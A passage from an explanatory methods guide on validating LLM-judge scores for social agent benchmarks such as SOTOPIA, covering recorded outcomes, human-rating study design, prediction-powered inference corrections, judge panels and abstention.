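Winning isn't always good evidence of social skill. In Sheriff of Nottingham, merchants try to get contraband past an inspector, who can search their bags or take a bribe. Qwen3-1.7B came first. As the inspector, it searched 84 percent of the bags offered with a bribe. GPT-5-mini and GPT-4o often took the bribe, which earned them more gold than a search would have but let the smugglers gain even more. The small model's habit of searching suited the rules, but its win doesn't show that it was better at reading people.

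Games could be more useful for checking the secret dimension. In Chameleon, most players know a secret word and have to hint at it without revealing it to the one player who doesn't. A program can search the transcript for the word. GPT-4o never used the word as a clue but said it during the discussion in 96 percent of its games. Comparing a judge's scores on the secret dimension with the results of thousands of such searches would test the judge on many leaks, which SOTOPIA's human-rated conversations can't do.

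### Which social goals leave a record

Some social goals have a result that a program can check, while others exist mainly in somebody's mind:

| Goal | Possible record | What the record leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| A good price | The price compared with the most the buyer would pay or the least the seller would accept | Whether the two would trade again |
| An agreement | Whether both sides accepted | Whether the terms were any good |
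| A deal on several issues | Points for each term | How the parties treated each other |
| A customer's request | The final state of the database | Whether the customer felt heard |
| Winning a game | The score under the rules | Luck and the strength of the opponents |
| Keeping a fact private | A search for the word or number | Hints and paraphrases |
| Comforting someone | None | How the person felt |
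| Building trust | None in a single conversation | Whether the person would rely on the agent later |

*The Language of Bargaining* (2026) measures a buyer's advantage as the most the buyer would pay minus the final price. If the buyer of the antique chair would pay up to 90 dollars and pays 84, the advantage is 6 dollars. This calculation doesn't require a judge, but it requires the buyer's limit, and SOTOPIA's scenario specifies only a target of 80 dollars.

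A single negotiation can have both kinds of goal. *[Re] Benchmarking LLM Capabilities in Negotiation through Scoreable Games* (2026) re-examines a six-party negotiation in which each party has a private number of points for every possible deal and a minimum it will accept. A formula can determine whether a deal is acceptable, but the original study had GPT-4 read the conversation to check whether any party had revealed its private points.

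When no outcome was recorded, the best reference is usually the person on the other side of the interaction. Negotiation researchers often use the Subjective Value Inventory, a questionnaire about a negotiator's experience. Of the four parts that *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (2026) lists, only the terms have an obvious record. The other three are the negotiator's feelings about their own performance, the fairness of the process, and the relationship.

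These other parts matter even if they don't predict success. In *Advancing AI Negotiations*, Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025) ran about 120,000 negotiations between agents that followed instructions written by competition entrants. Agents with warmer instructions made a better impression and reached more deals, but got less out of each deal. A benchmark that scored only the terms of completed deals would count warmth as a weakness, while one that scored only whether the agents agreed would reward an agent for giving in. The finding about impressions is less certain than the one about deals, because most of the impression ratings came from other agents, whose ratings correlated with people's at only 0.54.

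*Be Selfish, But Wisely* (2023) points out that satisfaction also matters more when people expect to meet again. In that study, people were more satisfied with agents trained to be fair than with selfish ones, and liked the fair agents more. They also won more points against the fair agents, so some of their satisfaction reflected the outcome.

Real customers seem to care both about how they are treated and about whether the task gets done. *Dimensionality in Satisfaction Ratings* (2026) examined a model's wrong predictions of customer ratings. In 34.9 percent of them, the model had undervalued things like being heard or a clean handoff to someone else. In another 27.7 percent, it had given too much weight to a helpful tone when the task wasn't done. Unlike GAUGE's raters, those customers could often tell directly that they hadn't got what they came for.

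Bodhwani and colleagues accept that satisfaction is a valid measure of experience and recommend reporting it alongside task success. This is a reason to keep SOTOPIA's relationship score separate from goal completion. Maya and Leo have to share a flat after they settle who gets the larger bedroom, and a record of who got it wouldn't show whether they are still on speaking terms.

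## Designing a validation study and correcting judge scores

Few social episodes have a recorded outcome, so most research groups that want to use a judge have to check its scores against human ratings. A correlation from someone else's study is a poor substitute, because a judge's agreement with human raters and its average offset from their scores both change with the judge, the agents and the scenarios. With a few hundred human ratings of its own episodes, a group can find where its judge goes wrong and correct the judge's average scores.

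### What the scores will decide

The group should first write down what it will do with the scores, because each use depends on a different property of the judge:

| Use of the scores | What the human ratings must show |
|---|---|
| Ranking agents of very different ability | The judge puts the agents in the same order as raters do |
| Choosing between two similar agents | The judge's offset is nearly the same for both |
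| Accepting any agent above a fixed score | The offset is small, or known precisely |
| Picking conversations to train on | The judge and raters agree about conversations on the same task |
| Catching leaks, lies or rule-breaking | The judge finds most of the violations that people find |

The group should also decide how big a difference would change its decision, since this determines how many ratings it needs.

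### Which episodes people should rate

Suppose the group wants to compare three agents (an untrained model, the same model after training, and a rival from another family) and has 1,000 episodes from each. Each agent needs its own human-rated sample because the judge's offset may differ between agents. A computer should draw each sample at random, because someone who picks interesting conversations will probably pick unusual ones. If the agents attempted the same tasks, raters should score episodes from the same tasks for each agent, so that differences in task difficulty cancel out.

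*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (Arawjo, 2026) recommends at least 30 human-rated items per agent or condition. The accompanying software does not report corrected statistics for fewer than 15 such items.

Random samples contain few hard scenarios and very few violations. A group can over-sample both if it then weights each episode by the number of episodes it represents. For example, suppose the judge reports a leaked secret in 40 of 1,000 episodes. Raters read all 40, plus a random 80 of the other 960. They confirm 30 of the reported leaks and find 4 more among the 80. Each of those 80 episodes represents 12, so the estimated total is 30 + 4 × 12, or 78 leaks, of which the judge caught 38 percent. Without the weights, the leak rate would appear to be 34 in 120, or 28 percent instead of 8. The estimate is still rough, because finding 4 leaks in 80 episodes is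 compatible with anything from 13 to 118 missed leaks in the 960.

The group must not use these samples to improve the judge. If it reads the disagreements and rewrites the prompt to fix them, the judge will look more accurate on the rated episodes than it is on the rest. Arawjo compares even informal adjustments of this kind to p-hacking and advises tuning the prompt on a separate set.

### Collecting the scores

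Raters should work independently, without seeing the judge's scores. They also shouldn't know which agent they are reading or whether it has been trained. Each rater should read a similar number of episodes from every agent, so that a strict rater doesn't lower one agent's average more than the others'.

A second judge from another model family should score all the same episodes. In an experiment with four families, Awuni and colleagues found that changing which families were on a panel altered 18.5 percent of pairwise results, compared with a panel that represented all four equally. The second judge also provides an easy check on the sampling. After correction against the same human ratings, both judges' averages estimate the average score that people would give. If the two corrected averages differ by more than chance allows, the rated episodes probably don't represent the rest.

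### Correcting an average score

The correction is called *prediction-powered inference*. It combines many judge scores with a few human ones:

corrected mean = mean judge score on all episodes + mean of (human score − judge score) on the rated episodes

Suppose the judge gives the trained agent an average score of 7.8 over 1,000 episodes. On a random sample of 100 of those episodes, human raters score the agent an average of 1.9 points lower than the judge does. The corrected mean is 7.8 − 1.9 = 5.9.

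Its standard error depends on both samples:

standard error = √(sⱼ² / N + sₕ₋ⱼ² / n)

Here sⱼ is the standard deviation of the judge's scores on the N episodes, and sₕ₋ⱼ is the standard deviation of the human-minus-judge differences on the n rated ones. If these are 1.5 and 2.0, the standard error is √(0.00225 + 0.04), or about 0.21, and the 95 percent interval runs from 5.5 to 6.3. The judge's scores alone would give a much narrower interval, 7.7 to 7.9, but it would be nearly two points too high.

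Almost all of the remaining uncertainty comes from the 100 rated episodes. Even a million more judge scores would only reduce the standard error from 0.21 to 0.20.

The correction works even if no one knows why the judge's scores are too high, but it fixes only the average. Subtracting 1.9 from every score leaves the episodes in the same order, so if the judge ranks the wrong training conversations highest, they will still rank highest after the correction. The correction also treats the raters' average as the truth, so any mistake the raters share stays in the result.

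Judge scores need correcting even when they agree well with human scores. Arawjo shows this with 860 real student essays on four topics, whose human scores didn't differ significantly between topics (p = 0.47). Six judges from different providers scored the essays, and their average agreed well with the human scores on a sample (weighted kappa = 0.66). But a test on the raw judge scores found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), because the judges scored one topic slightly too high and another slightly too low. After correction, the difference was no longer significant (p = 0.31). When Arawjo repeated the corrected analysis with 300 different random samples of human-rated essays, it produced a false finding 3.7 percent of the time.

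In Arawjo's simulations with rating scales, raw judge scores were most likely to produce a false finding when weighted kappa was between 0.80 and 0.90. A likely reason is that a small bias is more likely to appear statistically significant when the judge's scores are less noisy.

The correction can fail when the sample contains no disagreements. In the leak example, the judge misses about 48 leaks and reports 10 false ones, so it disagrees with people on about 6 percent of episodes. A random sample of 30 would show perfect agreement about one time in six, and the correction would then treat the judge as error-free. Arawjo suggests adding two artificial items per condition and disclosing that they are artificial. On these items, the judge errs by the smallest possible amount, once in each direction.

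### How many ratings are enough

The judge's contribution depends on its correlation with raters. In the trained agent's case, suppose the human scores have a standard deviation of 2.5, which implies a correlation of 0.60. The number of human ratings that would be equally informative without a judge is

effective ratings = n / [1 − r² × (1 − n / N)]

With 100 ratings and 1,000 judge scores, this is 100 / (1 − 0.36 × 0.9), or 148. Using the judge has therefore saved the group from rating 48 more episodes.

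The formula assumes that the judge's scores get the best possible weight. A refinement known as PPI++ estimates this weight, λ, from the data:

corrected mean = mean human score on the rated episodes + λ × (judge's mean on all episodes − judge's mean on the rated episodes)

Setting λ to 1 gives the simple correction, and setting it to 0 leaves out the judge's scores, which is sensible if they are unrelated to people's scores.

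Applying the formula to GPT-4's 2023 correlations on SOTOPIA shows how much such a judge would add to 100 ratings per dimension:

| Dimension | r | r² | Effective ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal completion | 0.71 | 0.50 | 183 |
| Financial and material benefits | 0.62 | 0.38 | 153 |
| Relationship | 0.56 | 0.31 | 139 |
| Believability | 0.45 | 0.20 | 122 |
| Social rules | 0.33 | 0.11 | 111 |
| Knowledge | 0.33 | 0.11 | 111 |
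| Secret | 0.22 | 0.05 | 105 |

Arawjo recommends aiming for an r² of at least 0.4 and discarding a judge if its r² is below about 0.2. Only goal completion reaches 0.4, while the social rules, knowledge and secret dimensions fall below 0.2. These figures may be optimistic because the 2023 correlations pool several agents.

Comparing two agents takes more ratings than scoring one. If each agent's score has the standard error from the example, the difference between them has a standard error of 0.21 × √2, or 0.29, and a margin of about ±0.57 points. With 30 ratings each, the margin is about ±1.0. The group would need about 290 rated episodes per agent to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a true difference of half a point, or fewer if both agents played the same tasks. Even rating all 1,000 episodes from each agent would not give them that chance of detecting a difference of 0.2 points,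 which is about the size of SAVOIR's lead over GPT-4o.

Spreading the same number of readings over more episodes reduces the standard error. Suppose each of the 100 episodes in the example had three raters, and a single rater's noise had a standard deviation of 1.5 points. Spreading those 300 readings over 300 episodes would reduce the standard error from 0.21 to about 0.14. But a study with only one rater per episode can't measure the human ceiling. A sensible compromise is to have three people rate perhaps 50 episodes per agent and one person rate each of the others. At the rates Zhou and colleagues paid, 300 readings would cost between $620 and $930.

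Small samples can be enough for a rough ranking. *LLMs Judging LLMs* (2025) used prediction-powered inference and the correct answers to only 5 percent of the items to rank models on exam-style benchmarks. On two of the benchmarks, the rankings correlated with the true ones at 0.77 and 0.79, but the intervals around these correlations extended below 0.5.

### Why each agent needs its own correction

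Sharing one correction between all agents would save a lot of rating, but it fails when the judge's offset differs. Suppose the rival agent gets 7.2 from the judge, and people score it only 0.9 points lower:

| | Trained agent | Rival | Trained agent's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's mean | 7.8 | 7.2 | +0.6 |
| Mean human-minus-judge difference | −1.9 | −0.9 | |
| Corrected separately | 5.9 | 6.3 | −0.4 |
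| Corrected by the average difference, −1.4 | 6.4 | 5.8 | +0.6 |

A shared correction subtracts the same amount from both agents' scores, so it can't change the gap between them. With separate corrections, the trained agent's lead becomes −0.4, with an interval from about −1.0 to 0.2. The interval rules out the 0.6-point lead in the judge's scores, but it includes zero, so it doesn't establish that the rival is better. Using an untrained agent's correction for its trained version is especially unsafe, because the offset grew so much with training in *SOTOPIA-π*.

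With pass-or-fail verdicts, a shared correction can make the error worse. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) corrects such verdicts with the judge's sensitivity (the share of true successes it passes) and specificity (the share of true failures it fails):

true success rate = (judge's pass rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The denominator, Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses at random. Suppose two agents each achieve half of their goals, and the judge has a sensitivity of 0.9 for both. Its specificity is 0.7 for the first agent but only 0.5 for the second, because the second is more charming when it fails. The judge therefore passes 60 percent of the first agent's episodes and 70 percent of the second's. Correcting both scores with the first agent's error rates gives 50 percent and 67 percent, which widens the false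 gap from 10 points to 17.

Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a severe case in real data. On biology exam questions, Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. The raw verdicts of one judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind, and a shared correction put it 33.0 points behind, with an interval that excluded zero. Separate PPI++ corrections correctly put Gemma ahead, but by 14.9 points, about three times the true gap, and the interval excluded the true value. The judge's J was only 0.09 on Gemma's answers, so its verdicts on them were barely better than chance.

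A shared correction can still mislead when the judge's error rates look similar for both models. On maths questions, J didn't differ significantly between the two models, and their true accuracy differed by only 0.3 points. The shared correction still gave Qwen a significant lead of 8.9 points, while separate corrections gave it a lead of 0.9 points, which wasn't significant.

A correction can also fail on situations that the raters never saw. Bodhwani and colleagues used human ratings to adjust their judge for each of the six customer personalities in GAUGE. On the data used to fit the adjustment, the judge's rank correlation rose from 0.71 to 0.80. When they left out each personality in turn and applied an adjustment fitted on the other five, the correlation was 0.68, lower than with no adjustment. This is evidence against publishing one correction for other people to apply to new agents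 and scenarios. It doesn't apply to prediction-powered inference, which corrects only the set of episodes that the rated sample came from.

### Checklists and judge panels

A better judge would need less correction, but the evidence for the usual ways of improving one is mixed. Checklists work well when the task has already been broken into clear subgoals, as in the customer-service study by Chong and colleagues. Automatically written checklists are less dependable. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (Furuhashi, Nakayama and colleagues, 2025) tested eight judges with checklists that GPT-4o wrote in six different ways. The judges used a checklist only when their verdicts varied over ten repeated runs. This made a significant difference in 20 of 48 combinations of judge and checklist type when the judges compared two answers, and in none when they gave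 scores from 1 to 5.

SOTOPIA's judges give scores, so the second result is more relevant to them. However, it comes from only 250 answers, and the experts who rated those answers agreed weakly, with correlations of 0.35 on the easy tasks and 0.52 on the hard ones. A modest improvement would be hard to detect with such noisy ratings.

Averaging several judges helps if their errors are independent, but models tend to make the same mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on questions such as whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority of 100 human answers as the reference. If k judges' errors have an average correlation of c, the panel is worth

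effective judges = k / [1 + (k − 1) × c]

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are worth 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation can't raise this figure above 1 / 0.391, or about 2.6. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found a similar loss in a panel of ten, which was worth 3.51 independent judges. Counting each judge's vote as a separate observation therefore makes a result look more certain than it is.

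On one of Kohli's three data sets, the panel of nine judges was right 72.0 percent of the time and its best member 71.8 percent. On the other two, the best member beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points. More elaborate methods, such as weighting the judges by accuracy, recovered at most 11 percent of the accuracy lost to shared errors. A panel still has some value for a group that doesn't know which judge is best. On the first data set, the judges averaged 67.5 percent, so the panel beat a randomly chosen judge by 4.5 points on average.

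In GAUGE, averaging four judges did not reduce Claude Opus 4.8's 31 percent error rate on close pairs of agents, and GPT-5.4 alone did about as well. Bodhwani and colleagues tried 21 signals in all, including other combinations of judges, and none beat the best single judge. Running one judge repeatedly is also unlikely to help much, because repeated scores of the same transcripts were consistent, with a reliability of 0.87.

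### Abstention and referral to people

Abstention helped in GAUGE. When the judge did not rank agents whose average scores differed by no more than its sampling noise, its error rate on the remaining close pairs fell to 14.8 percent. The evidence is limited because the judge ranked as few as 31 percent of the close pairs, or 27 pairs. A rate of 14.8 percent would mean 4 errors in 27, which is compatible with a true error rate from about 4 to 34 percent. A group still needs human ratings or recorded outcomes for the pairs the judge does not rank.

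A judge can also abstain on single items. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, developed a procedure with a statistical guarantee for choosing the better of two answers:

1. Ask the judge for a verdict several times, each time with sample verdicts from a different human annotator, and average the resulting probabilities. The judge is confident if the simulated annotators agree.
2. Collect human verdicts on a calibration set of about 500 items.
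3. Start with a very strict confidence threshold and lower it step by step. At each step, calculate an upper limit on how often the judge disagrees with people above the threshold.
4. Stop before that limit exceeds the permitted rate of disagreement.
5. Accept the judge's confident verdicts, and pass the remaining items to a stronger judge with its own threshold. If no judge is confident, leave the item undecided.

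On conversations with chatbots, GPT-4 alone agreed with people about 78 percent of the time. With a target of 85 percent agreement, the procedure decided 63 percent of the items and met the target in 91 percent of 1,000 random trials. A GPT-4 threshold chosen just because it reached the target on the calibration set met it in only 54 percent of trials. The guarantee also held when the test items came from models that weren't in the calibration set.

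The procedure refers uncertain items to stronger models, so sending any that remain undecided to people would be an extra step. The undecided items are also harder for people. Annotators agreed with their majority 81.5 percent of the time on these items, compared with 90.2 percent on the items the judges decided, so a group that sends undecided items to people should plan for several raters per item.

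*Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) extends the idea to numerical scores by putting a prediction interval around each one, meant to contain the human score 90 percent of the time. An episode scored 7 with an interval from 3 to 9 would need a human reader, while one scored 7 with an interval from 6 to 8 would not. The study tested this method on summaries and reasoning, and neither paper tested social episodes.

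Referral is most useful when each individual score matters, as in the selection of training conversations. For an agent's average, a random sample requires fewer human ratings. If a judge left 37 percent of 1,000 episodes undecided, people would have to rate 370 of them, compared with 100 in the earlier example. If the group dropped the undecided episodes, the remaining average would describe only the easy cases. The group also couldn't correct the judge using the referred episodes alone, because they would contain none of its confident mistakes. For example, a judge that overlooks Leo's contradictory claims about where he works may give him a perfect score for social rules with complete confidence.

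### What to report and when to repeat the study

The report should give the judge's exact model version, settings and prompt, how the group drew the rated episodes, who the raters were, and how it combined their scores. The results should appear separately for each agent and dimension. For the trained agent's goal completion, they might look like this, with three raters per episode:

| Result | Estimate | 95% interval |
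|---|---|---|
| Judge offset | +1.9 | 1.5 to 2.3 |
| Corrected mean | 5.9 | 5.5 to 6.3 |
| Judge's correlation with the mean of all three raters | 0.60 | 0.46 to 0.71 |
| Judge's average correlation with the mean of two raters | 0.57 | 0.42 to 0.69 |
| One rater's average correlation with the mean of the other two | 0.58 | 0.43 to 0.70 |
| Corrected lead over the rival | −0.4 | −1.0 to 0.2 |

The fourth and fifth rows compare the judge and a typical rater against the same target. Here the judge agrees with people about as well as another person would, yet it still overrates the agent by almost two points. If the agents' ranking changes after correction, the report should show both orders. When a judge is poor, Fiedler advises making a weaker claim instead of looking for the correction that gives the most favourable answer.

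Changing the judge doesn't require new human ratings, because the new judge can score the episodes that people have already rated. Each new or retrained agent needs its own human ratings, because the judge's offset from human ratings is unknown for that agent. SOTOPIA's human ratings from 2023 therefore can't be used to correct any judge's scores for today's agents.

Bodhwani and colleagues recommend repeating the full check when the judge, the simulated user or the range of agents changes, or when the candidates are nearly equal, instead of at fixed intervals. Between checks, they use a free program that records whether each conversation ran to completion. On their deliberately broken agents, the program's results correlated with task success at 0.87, slightly better than the judge's 0.80. But in the main experiment, only 3.5 percent of failed conversations had stopped early, so the program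 would have missed nearly all the failures.
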